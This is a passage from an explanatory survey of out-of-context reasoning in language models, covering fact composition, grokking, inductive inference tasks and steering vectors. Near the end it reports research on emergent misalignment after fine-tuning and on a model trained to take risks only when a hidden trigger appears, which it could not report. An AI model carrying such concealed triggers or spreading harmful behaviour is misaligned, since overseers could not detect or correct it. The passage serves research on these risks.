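For 450 of the sets, the training data included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without, to teach the models to combine two facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 paraphrases of each question, this made 68,580 training examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

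All four models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored at chance. The two open models' probabilities showed no hidden learning either, as in the tests of the reversal curse. Throughout training, both models gave the right answers almost the same probability as randomly shuffled answers.

To rule out the possibility that the model stored the facts in the wrong order, the researchers then trained Llama 3 on the first facts while updating only layers 0 to 12, and on the second facts while updating only layers 12 to 24. Accuracy without written steps stayed at chance. They also added a training target that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity partway through the network. The model learned to do this for its training questions but not for new ones.

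Two changes to the set-up raised the score above zero. The first put both facts in the same training document, with Russ's marriage in one sentence and Hay's birthplace in the next. The model still succeeded when a few sentences about the couple's heights and hobbies separated the two facts. It did worse when the document also listed the facts for three other couples. With ten other couples, its accuracy fell to chance, although it still gave the right answers more probability than random ones. The second change skipped the fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, along with those about ten other couples.

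The result for shared documents is weaker evidence of composition than it looks. As Balesni and colleagues point out, Showing follows Russ in the same document, so training can link the two names directly. The model may then need only one lookup to answer. Training would still have combined the premises beforehand, as Evans suggested it might, but whoever wrote the document had already put both facts in it.

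Models succeeded most clearly when they had to combine one invented fact with one real one. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created Nadia's favourite language or when it was released, without naming Scala. The model knew from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no text had linked him to the invented Nadia. The researchers built 17 small datasets of this kind, on subjects such as favourite languages and countries of birth, and asked 63 types of question about them.

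The models recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. They answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, well above chance. They could hardly combine facts they didn't know, so the highest score to expect was roughly 65%, and they reached nearly a third of that. Unlike in the test with two invented facts, the models had no practice on two-hop questions.

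This shows that language models can, at least sometimes, combine separately learned facts without writing out intermediate steps. Balesni and colleagues found the difference between the two tests surprising and did not explain it. Whether a fact came from pretraining or fine-tuning is not enough to explain the difference, because the model could use the invented fact about Nadia, which also came from fine-tuning.

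### Real facts without shortcuts

Experiments with invented facts show what a model can do with knowledge it has just learned. To test how well models combine facts they learned in pretraining, researchers have to use real facts and exclude shortcuts some other way. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for this purpose called SOCRATES.

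Their main example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, where she was also born, so a model could get it right by associating her with her own country, or by giving a common answer to questions about countries. The researchers rejected types of question where a more direct link between the subject and the answer was likely. They then searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of them.

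If a model still gave the right answer when the researchers replaced the person's name with "the person" or left the person out altogether, they discarded the question for that model as guessable. They also discarded right answers where the model had written out the bridge entity or listed several candidates.

Their measure is called *latent composability*. Let K be the set of questions for which the model answers both single-hop questions correctly, minus the discarded ones. Then

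latent composability = (two-hop questions in K answered correctly) ÷ (all questions in K).

In a made-up example, a model knows both facts for 400 of a test's 1,000 questions. It answers 120 of those 400 correctly, but it can guess 30 of these answers without the person's name, and it reaches another 20 by writing out the bridge entity. Removing those 50 leaves 350 questions in K and 70 right answers, so latent composability is 70 ÷ 350, or 20%. Without the exclusions, it would be 120 ÷ 400, or 30%. The 600 questions for which the model lacks a fact don't count against it, because they test its knowledge and not its ability to combine facts.

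Of the 41 models Yang and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest latent composability, at 8.4%. GPT-4o scored 7.6%, compared with 92.8% when it could write out its steps. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. Scores were about three times as high on a comparable set of questions with no protection against shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also found that for 85% of the questions in an earlier test by Press and colleagues, the subject and answer appeared together in a single public training corpus.

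The low overall scores hide a very large difference between types of bridge entity:

| Bridge entity | Questions in the test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. A typical year question, like the one about Taylor Swift, asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. This form accounts for 4,484 of the questions. Because 96% of the test questions use years as bridge entities, the overall score is close to the score on year questions. A test made up mostly of country questions would have given the opposite impression of the same models.

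The country scores are based on few questions, all of them ones for which the model knew both facts. But the results for countries remained strong when the researchers used Google to extend their search for shortcuts to the whole web. They suspect that models do well on countries because pretraining text often presents facts about a country together or already combined. Many writers mention the capital or currency of the country someone comes from, but hardly anyone writes about who won a prize in the year a given physicist was born.

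The difference between countries and years also appears inside the models. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, Yang and colleagues found that they could read out the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year. With years, the model seems to fail more often at the first step, before the timing of the second step can matter.

Further evidence comes from OLMo 7B, whose developers published all its pretraining text in order. This let the researchers confirm that the subject and the answer of a question had never appeared together in any training sequence. They found 110 questions for which the model had learned both facts at some stage and guessing was unlikely. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, and in 12 of these it had learned the single facts before it began to give the two-hop answer. This is rare but fairly clean evidence that ordinary pretraining can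 produce the ability to combine separately learned facts.

A model may also use a shortcut and real composition together to reach a right answer. Balesni and colleagues cite work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found true two-hop circuits operating alongside shortcut ones.

### How small transformers learn to compose

None of these experiments explains why the same model can combine some facts but not others. To find out why, researchers have trained small networks from scratch on artificial worlds where they control every fact.

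Wang and colleagues used a world of 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, which made 40,000 single facts. The researchers randomly chose 95% of these (the practised facts) to build two-hop examples for training. The model learned the remaining 5% (the isolated facts) only as single facts. It had eight layers and the same basic design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had almost perfectly learned its training examples, but it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. The researchers continued training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these questions rose to nearly 100%. Improvement that comes long after a model has memorised its training data is called *grokking*. On questions that combined two isolated facts, accuracy remained at zero even after two million steps.

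Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network has to store. In one of their main runs, the training data contained 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop examples, or 7.2 examples for every practised fact. A network that memorised everything would need to store all 313,600 items. A network that composed would need to store the single facts in its lower layers and another copy of the practised ones in its upper layers for the second lookup, which is at most 80,000 items. The network learns the memorised solution first, but training also favours solutions that use the weights more efficiently, and this gradually moves it towards composition.

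This explanation predicts that a higher ratio of two-hop examples to single facts should speed up the change, because memorising becomes less efficient while composing stays about as efficient. The experiments confirmed this. With 18 two-hop examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding more data at the same ratio did not have this effect.

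It also explains the failure on isolated facts. Training doesn't push the network to store a second copy of a fact in its upper layers unless some training examples require that fact as the second hop. An isolated fact is therefore stored only in the lower layers, and the network identifies the bridge entity too late to look the fact up there.

Comparison does not have this problem. In another artificial world, the model learned attribute values for 1,000 entities and had to identify which of two entities had the larger value. After long training it succeeded even with isolated facts. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can retrieve both values in parallel from a single copy of each fact, and the upper layers can then compare them. This result suggests that the near-chance scores Allen-Zhu and Li found on some comparisons do not reflect a basic limit of transformers.

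A harder version of the comparison task also required *transitivity*, the rule that if a is younger than b and b is younger than c, then a is younger than c. The researchers withheld the attribute values of some entities and gave the model only a sample of their comparisons with other entities. To compare two such entities, the model had to connect them through two others, chosen from a great many. The small transformer scored 99.3%. It had inferred most of the missing values during training, although it was not trained to do so. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, had the relevant facts in their prompts and scored between 11% and 37%, where guessing would give 33%. Those scores are too old to show how a current model would do, but the small transformer's score shows how much a network can infer from facts learned through long training.

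Other researchers have since made the account of composition more exact. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a similar model and followed it through three stages:

1. The model memorises its training examples and can answer hardly any new two-hop questions.
2. It begins to answer new questions that combine two practised facts.
3. More slowly, it learns to answer questions whose first hop is an isolated fact, provided that the second hop is a practised one.

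The model never learned to use an isolated fact as the second hop. Ye and colleagues tested this by removing certain facts from the second position in every training example but leaving them elsewhere. The model then failed on exactly the questions that needed one of these facts as the second hop, though it could still use the same facts as the first.

They also found that the bridge entity was readable in the network's middle layers 92.1% of the time during the memorisation stage, before the model could combine any facts. So being able to read the bridge entity inside a model does not show that the model uses it. As the model learned to combine facts, its internal representations of the same bridge entity gradually became more alike across different questions. Once they were similar enough, the upper layers could process them in the same way, regardless of which question had led to the entity.

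*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why the second hop is so much harder. Suppose a model learns, as a separate fact, that Lennon's spouse is Ono. The lower layers retrieve Ono by the middle of the network, and the upper layers only have to convert this into the right output word. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive an internal representation of Lennon and have to retrieve his spouse from it. Learning the single fact does not train them to do this.

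Their measurements support this explanation. For single facts, a simple linear function could predict the network's final state almost perfectly from its state at layer 5, so the upper layers did little more than convert that state linearly. For two-hop questions, the prediction was much less accurate. Training the upper layers further on the isolated facts, presented as internal representations instead of words, greatly improved scores on questions the model had failed.

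A more efficient remedy is a *looped* network, which sends its output through the same layers again. On the second round, the lower layers receive Lennon and can use the only copy of the fact about his spouse. The next table gives the accuracy of looped models on new two-hop questions. A standard model stays near chance in the last two columns.

| Looped model and data | Both facts practised | Isolated fact first | Isolated fact second | Both facts isolated |
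|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, artificial world | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, artificial world | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, sentences from Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, sentences from Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

These results make it unlikely that the failure to combine facts is inherent in learning from text. The same facts and training examples were enough for the network to combine them once it could reuse its own lookups.

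The pattern in the small models also suggests an answer to the puzzle that Balesni and colleagues left open. When both of their facts were invented, the second one, such as Hay's birthplace, had never served as a second hop in training. When only the first was invented, the second was a real fact about Scala that pretraining had probably required in many indirect contexts. Small models can likewise use an isolated fact in the first position but not in the second. The same explanation would also account for the gap between countries and years. If it is right, a model should do much worse when the first fact is real and the second is invented, which Balesni and colleagues did not test.

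It is less clear how much grokking itself matters. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that models that have and have not grokked follow the same internal path on practised facts, and that the long training mainly fits memorised facts into this existing structure. It also finds that grokking and the composing circuit can each occur without the other. Large language models see most of their pretraining text only a few times, so they would be more likely to learn to combine facts if this did not require very long repetition.

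### True and false implications

The small models learned from thousands of two-hop examples, whereas Llama 3 connected Nadia to Odersky after fine-tuning on single facts alone. Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt attribute this kind of success to *extractive structures*, which are parts of the network, formed in pretraining, that retrieve a stored fact and produce one of its implications. When fine-tuning adds the fact that Alice lives in Paris, the structures that already derive people's languages from their cities can also derive Alice's. The test by Feng and colleagues used one invented fact, and Balesni and colleagues, who extended it, caution that the original results covered only one type of link, such as that between a person and a city.

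On this account, a model's ability to draw implications from a new fact depends on what it had already learned. It would have no existing structure to use for an invented relation between invented entities, which is consistent with the failure on Russ and Hay. But ordinary text also mentions marriages and birthplaces, so the account would have to explain why the structures for those relations did not help.

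Huang and colleagues tested their claim that sound and spurious conclusions have a common source. They invented a list of people and divided them into five groups. Everyone in a group shared a fact, such as living in Paris, and an implication, such as speaking French. The training data included the fact for everyone but the implication for only 20% of people, and they tested the model on the implication for the other 80%. In further versions, they made the implication unrelated to the fact by pairing cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with kinds of music.

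They ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with the most probable at rank 0. For the real pairing of cities and languages, the right answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13 in all five models tested, so it almost always ranked first. It was often close to the top for the arbitrary pairings too. In OLMo 7B, its average rank was 0.15 for countries and programming languages and 0.17 for sports and music. As few as four training examples per group were enough to produce this effect.

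The evidence for false implications is more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. A model that had learned only that the answer must be one of the five languages, and ranked those five first in random order, would give the right one an average rank of 2. Several results are close to this, such as 2.10 for Mistral 7B with mismatched cities and languages, and 1.84 for OLMo with professions and colours. Qwen 2 7B averaged 4.55 on the mismatched languages, no better than a random ordering of all ten answers. The models clearly learned some arbitrary associations, but they learned the real one more reliably, probably because it matched what they knew from pretraining.

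The paper also shows that a transformer with a single attention layer can make this kind of inference, but only if two of its weight matrices, W_O and W_V, stay separate during training. A model that replaces them with one combined matrix, W_OV = W_O W_Vᵀ, can represent the same solutions but doesn't learn to make the inference.

This happens because training the two matrices separately favours a product with a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Roughly, the model fits the data with as few independent patterns as possible. If many people who live in Paris also speak French, one pattern that covers both facts gives a smaller norm than a separate pattern for each. The model then applies the shared pattern to a new person who lives in Paris and predicts that they speak French too. The process does not depend on whether living in Paris causes people to speak French,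 so a coincidence in the training data produces the same effect.

When a model succeeds at OOCR by connecting Nadia to Odersky, it may have carried out two lookups, or fine-tuning may have moved its representation of Nadia closer to everything it associates with Scala. Both would give the right answer, but two lookups, which are composition in the strict sense, should produce fewer false implications.

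Even associations form better around some facts than others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates *active* facts, which support further inferences, from *inert* facts, which a model can recall but not build on in a given task. In its test, a model learns an arbitrary pairing, such as Paris with "crab", and the researchers check whether it extends the pairing to Munich. The best predictor of success was whether a simple linear function could read the relevant knowledge from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. This predicted generalisation better than recall did, and still predicted it after the researchers controlled for recall and for how often the subject occurred. Testing whether a model can recall a fact is therefore a poor way to tell whether it can use that fact.

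### Models of 2026

Most of the scores for large models in this section come from 2024 and no longer describe the best systems. In an informal comparison in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, did far better than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on multi-hop questions. The comparison used 24 newly written prompts, each given to both models at least 20 times, for a total of 540 attempts per model. The instructions forbade any reasoning before the answer, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning on any attempt.

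One series of prompts shortened the chain one step at a time. The longest version went from Albert Einstein's birth city to the longest river through that city, then to the national capital farthest downstream, and then to the inventor the capital's airport is named after. The model then had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The shorter versions named the city, the river or the capital in the prompt.

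| Starting point named in the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| The city | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The river | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The capital | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Starting from the capital, the model still had to find the inventor, count the letters and identify the element, and Astra did this every time. Another question asked for a physicist whose first name shares its first three letters with the grain used to make sake. Astra was right on all 20 attempts and Sol on none. Astra was still right every time when the question described Japan's flag and national drink instead of mentioning sake. It did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

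The lower scores could partly reflect luck. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so only about seven elements are plausible answers, and a model could sometimes guess the right one. Four correct answers out of 20 on the longest question are too few to rule out guessing. Repeating a prompt 50 times shows how consistently a model answers that question, but not how many such questions it can answer. The perfect scores on the shorter chains are harder to attribute to luck, especially since Sol rarely found the same answers.

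The comparison did not include the safeguards of SOCRATES. Although the questions were new, they used real facts, and some of the links in each chain may have appeared together in the training data. A model that had seen the capital's airport and the inventor's name together in many documents would have one less step to work out. But a shortcut for the whole chain is unlikely, because few people have had reason to connect a capital city with a chemical element through the length of a surname.

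Neither model, however, could decode a short message in cipher from a single worked example, a task that takes many small steps in a fixed order. Astra's success with well-known facts from pretraining also doesn't show that it could combine two newly learned facts, the task on which GPT-4o scored at chance. Repeating the experiment on Russ and Hay with Astra would test this.

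## Inferring a rule from examples scattered across the training data

A model needed two facts to connect Nadia to Martin Odersky, and its training text stated both outright. In inductive OOCR, no document states the fact the model needs, so the model must infer it from many small clues. *Connecting the Dots* introduced this kind of test with five tasks. Treutlein and colleagues ran all five on GPT-3.5 and four on GPT-4.

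### A city known only by its distances

The documents about City 50337 put it about 16,900 km from Sydney, about 11,800 km from Santiago and north of Kinshasa. The first distance places the city on a large circle around Sydney. The second places it on a circle around Santiago, which crosses the first at two points at most, and a third measurement is enough to tell which point is correct.

Treutlein and colleagues hid five cities in this way: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They wrote 5,045 documents about each, mostly comparing it with cities at least 2,000 km away so that the model could not just pick up the name of a nearby city. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with different code numbers.

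When the researchers asked which city a number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. In another test, the models had to pick a common local food from five options, with the four wrong ones from neighbouring countries. They gave the right food an average probability of 57%. The training documents did not mention food, so the models had to take the extra step of getting from the number to a country before choosing a dish.

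The prompts helped the models. Each one, in training and in testing, began by explaining that a GPS company had given the world's cities code numbers, which indicated that the hidden place was a real city. Using famous cities also helped. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Imprecise distances can't fully explain this error, since the models could distinguish London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul. The models seem to have been biased toward cities that appear often in pretraining text, and the evidence was too weak to overcome this bias.

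The models also didn't make full use of what they had inferred. Their estimates of the distance to new cities more than 2,000 km away were off by 283 km on average, but they did worse on closer cities. Someone who had worked out that the place was Paris would find its distance from London easier to estimate than its distance from Sydney. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble giving short distances because they had seen only long ones in training.

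### A function known only by its inputs and outputs

For the second task, Treutlein and colleagues gave 19 simple functions meaningless six-letter names. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 96,000 short Python programs, about half of which applied one function to one whole number and printed the result. One program printed −19 for kwoats(−75). That result fits either a function that divides by four and rounds down or one that adds 56, so the model needs other examples to distinguish them. The remaining programs gave practice at combining functions, but used only eight of the 19.

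The researchers then asked the models to write a definition of each function, although no training program had contained one. The models could define most of the simple functions at least some of the time, but had more trouble with functions that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2. They defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but never defined x + 5 correctly, often writing x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. They had apparently learned that the function added a small number but could not specify which. The researchers suggest several possible explanations for the difference between two such similar functions, including experimental noise.

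In a further experiment, the constants ranged from about −1,000 to 1,000, and the models could still define functions such as x + 883, which they are unlikely to have met often in pretraining. This weakens the objection that pretraining contains so many examples of adding small numbers that the models only have to recognise a familiar pattern.

*Inverting* a function means finding an input that gives a certain output. If a function that subtracts one has returned −76, the input was −75. The models did this better than the baseline, even though every training example gave the input before the output. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model can do this despite the reversal curse by using what it already knows about inverting functions. Once it connects the function's name to x − 1, it only has to solve n − 1 = −76. The curse applies to arbitrary pairs such as Daphne Barrington and her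 film, where there is no equation to solve.

*Composing* functions means feeding the output of one into another. The researchers tested the models on combining functions that had not appeared in the combination practice. Accuracy exceeded the baseline by 6% for composition and by 20% for adding or subtracting two functions' outputs. Without practice combining other functions, the task was too hard for the models to achieve even these small gains. This difficulty resembles the one with Russ and Hay, where models learned both facts but could not chain them.

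### Coins, hidden bits and unlabelled mixtures

A single coin flip is much weaker evidence than a distance. In the coins task, each document reported one flip of one of four coins, and the biased coins landed on their favoured side either 70% or 80% of the time. A flip that lands on the favoured side multiplies the odds of 80% over 70% by 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, and a flip that lands on the other side multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that even an ideal reasoner would need at least 122 flips to choose correctly between the two biases 90% of the time.

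Every model was most likely to answer 0.8, whichever coin it had trained on, so raw accuracy was low. But the models trained on the more biased coins were more likely to give that answer. From this difference, the researchers could identify the coins that 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had trained on. The models had therefore combined evidence from many documents, despite their low accuracy.

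In the parity task, eight names each stood for 0 or 1, and each document recorded whether the sum of four to six of them was odd or even. Combining documents can reveal a name's value. For example, if a + b + c is odd and a + b is even, then c must be 1. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%. This is weaker evidence of combining documents than it seems, because a name could occur more than once in a sum, and two copies of the same name cancel out. If sums of four, five and six names were equally common, about 6% of the documents would reduce to the value of a single name. The model could have learned the values from these without combining equations, though it still had to account for the cancellation.

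| Task | Evidence in one document | Question | GPT-3.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | One distance or direction | Which city is it? | 56% |
| Locations | One distance or direction | Which of five foods is common there? | 57% |
| Functions | One input and output | What is the definition? | About 65% for x − 1, none for x + 5 |
| Coins | One flip | Is the bias 0.7 or 0.8? | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models distinguishable |
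| Parity | Whether a sum is odd or even | Is this name 0 or 1? | 80% |
| Mixture of Functions | Three pairs from one of two functions | Which two functions are in use? | Poor, but above the baseline |

The models did poorly on the mixture task, in which nothing had a name, even though they had learned to predict its training data almost perfectly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the test questions in all four tasks given to both. In three of these, including the mixture task, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so there it was better at using what it had learned. This is some evidence that inductive OOCR improves with scale, although OpenAI may have built or fine-tuned the two models differently.

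GPT-3.5 generally did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. In that setting, it essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity tasks but beat the baseline on both function tasks. It also composed functions better from examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 with the city documents in its prompt, though still not as well as fine-tuned models. A current model might easily solve most of the tasks by reasoning in writing about the documents in its prompt, but that would be reasoning in context.

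### Models that describe their own tendencies

The hidden fact can also be about the model itself. In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published experiments in which they trained models to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option, without labeling which was which. They then asked the models to describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that was asked about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries and answered "Risk-seeking".

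Such a model might be guessing from a stereotype when it calls itself "risk-seeking", which is an easy thing to say. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues made guessing harder by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to weigh several attributes of each option when making decisions, using randomly generated weights. The models could not work out these weights from a general idea of how people or language models decide. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they could still report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

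Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) report in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* that a model's description of itself can also change with further training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause emergent misalignment, in which harmful behaviour spreads beyond the training topic. The fine-tuned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and this difference shrank after training that reversed the misalignment.

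*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives reason to be careful with such results. Its experiments trained models to predict their own behaviour, and on one test their predictions improved. But predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models also improved, because fine-tuning had made each model's behaviour more typical. Only the models' improvement beyond that counts as self-knowledge. This objection hardly applies to the random weights, which the behaviour of other models would not predict, but it could apply to general ratings of harmfulness.

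### Traits that spread from narrow data

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported "weird generalization", in which training a model on very narrow data changes its behaviour much more widely. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* cites their model that learned to give nineteenth-century bird names and then acted as if it were from the nineteenth century in general. The training data didn't logically imply this broader trait, since the rule "use old names for birds" fits the data just as well.

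In another of the December experiments, the training data consisted of biographical details that each fit many people but together point to one. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, built a related test around six historical figures. They put 90 to 102 such details about a figure in the prompt. For Hitler, these include that the person travels under the name "Wolf" and has a dog called Blondi, and the model is asked for the person's name or the name of his doctor. The test measures in-context learning, because the details are in the prompt, but the researchers ran it on successive snapshots of OLMo 3, an open model family, to see how the ability develops during pretraining.

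The version with 32 billion weights named Hitler about 90% of the time from two trillion training tokens onward, but its accuracy on the follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% from one snapshot to the next. Wen and colleagues found similar swings when they fine-tuned the snapshots on the functions and locations tasks. The same training data produced inductive OOCR in some snapshots but not others, while scores on common benchmarks remained stable.

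Random evaluation noise is an unlikely cause because the benchmark scores were stable. Ordinary fluctuation between training steps is also unlikely, since one more step hardly changed a snapshot's answers. Wen and colleagues think general and shallow ways of solving a problem compete for limited capacity inside the model, and that the latest pretraining data may determine which prevails. If so, a failed test of OOCR on one version of a model is weak evidence about what the same kind of model can do.

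It is also hard to predict which trait a model will pick up. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry, a computer scientist at Columbia University, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 98 examples of supporting sports teams from coastal American states and another on 99 examples of supporting teams from the South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, and recorded nine questions in advance to test this.

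Both copies changed their political answers in much the same way, with no clear lean to either side. Both often answered 0 when asked how much they supported the US immigration enforcement agency on a scale from 0 to 9, where the original model had answered 5. They may have learned to express opinions, since the training data consisted of questions about personal taste with definite answers, or they may have become less coherent. A reader who saw only the successful cases of weird generalization would overestimate how reliably models draw the inference a person would expect.

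*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds more regularity in how strongly a trait spreads. Let p_in be the share of responses that show the trait in the domain used for training, and p_out the share in some other domain. The relationship between the two often follows

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a · Φ⁻¹(p_in) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and a and b are constants. The pattern held across several families of models. It could help developers predict how far a known trait will carry over, but they would first have to know which trait the model had learned.

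### One added vector

All these results raise the question of what fine-tuning changes inside the model. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the answer in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. As text passes through the network, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. The researchers found that for several OOCR tasks, fine-tuning mainly adds one fixed list of numbers, v, to the activations h at some layer:

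h′ = h + v.

Researchers call v a *steering vector* because adding it steers the model towards some idea. A vector associated with caution, for example, makes cautious choices more likely, and may also make the word "cautious" more likely when the model describes itself. A single change can then explain both the choices that training rewarded and the self-description that was absent from the training data.

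The researchers had fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. They measured what an adapter in one layer added to the activations on two passages, one from the training data and one about the battle of Trafalgar. For each task they collected 40 additions, one for each of the last 20 tokens in each passage. Almost every pair of additions pointed along the same line. The adapter had learned to do nearly the same thing regardless of the text, although it could have learned to respond differently to different text.

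They then discarded the adapters and trained single vectors from scratch. On the risk, locations and functions tasks, these vectors matched or outperformed the adapters in tests of OOCR. The words most closely associated with the vector extracted from the safe-choice model's adapter included "cautious", "lowering" and several foreign words for "reduce". The vector for Tokyo could not be interpreted this way. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the approach to other trained behaviours and finds that one vector can largely reproduce a model's ability to describe them.

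The vector is constant, but where it is added depends on the task. For risk, Wang, Engels and colleagues added it at the last token before the answer, whatever the prompt was about. For cities and functions, they added it only where the code name appeared. In the city and function tasks, the vector works much like the meaning of a new word, and the rest of the network processes "City 12345" roughly as it would the real city's name.

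Their explanation is that the model already represents the relevant concept and has circuits that use it for many purposes, so fine-tuning only has to activate it. The learned vector for London does not resemble the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for the code name, although a simple version of this explanation predicts that it would. Repeated training runs also produced considerably different vectors. The explanation can still be right if many different changes at one layer lead later layers to the same concept, but then "the London vector" is a misleading description of what the model learned.

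A much harder test of the explanation, on conditional behaviour, gave an unclear result. The researchers trained Gemma to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Surprisingly, adding one vector at the last token produced this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples. The vector may have changed how the last token attends to earlier parts of the prompt, so that the vector's effect depended on whether the trigger was there. However, neither this model nor the LoRA version could report that it had a trigger, so the experiment leaves open whether some forms of OOCR need more than a vector.

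Wang, Engels and colleagues did not test the coins, parity or mixture-of-functions tasks. When they trained adapters on all layers, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, they found almost no OOCR on the cities and functions tasks. The effect appeared only when they restricted training to one layer, which may favour simple solutions. OpenAI has not disclosed how it fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the original results may have a different cause.

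### Whether choosing an existing concept counts as inference

The trained model can be described fairly well as having a new label attached to what it already knew about Paris. A sceptic could conclude from this that the model never reasoned, but the description leaves out how training linked the label to Paris rather than to any other city the model knew.

When researchers train only the vector, they look for the value of v that makes the observed answers as probable as possible:

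v* = argmin_v − Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; v),

where xᵢ is a question in the training data, such as the distance to Sydney, and yᵢ is its answer. Statisticians use the same principle, called maximum likelihood, to estimate a coin's bias from a series of flips. The statistician also chooses from a range of values that were available beforehand, and nobody would deny that this is inference. By the same standard, settling on Paris because it fits thousands of noisy measurements is inference too. The Ankara case shows it going wrong in a familiar way, with prior expectations outweighing the evidence.

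However, the inference happens during training, and the models had 5,045 documents for each city, whereas a person with a globe could find Paris from a handful of distances. Treutlein and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of documents that would work, so the models may need far fewer.

The constant-vector account is a stronger objection to claims about new concepts. If fine-tuning works by activating something the model already represents, success at naming Paris is no evidence that a model could infer something that has no name yet. The function x + 883 is an intermediate case. The model probably had no separate concept of it, but it had already learned addition and the number 883, and defining the function only requires combining them.

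### Hidden structure that the model had no name for

An experiment on concepts absent from pretraining has to control the pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The models saw only statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", from seven kinds of geometric task. They never saw coordinates or ordinary language, so they could not rely on knowledge of real cities. Each city's two coordinates on a flat map would be enough to explain every statement.

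The models formed internal maps of the cities, though the maps varied in quality. To test whether a model could use its map for something new, Yang and Park fine-tuned it to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from both groups, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

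They repeated this with 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. All learned to predict the pretraining statements about equally well, yet their scores on the test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models reached 30%, and 216 scored too low to count as generalising. Almost none of this variation showed in the ordinary results, since the typical model scored 89% on new angle questions within a group.

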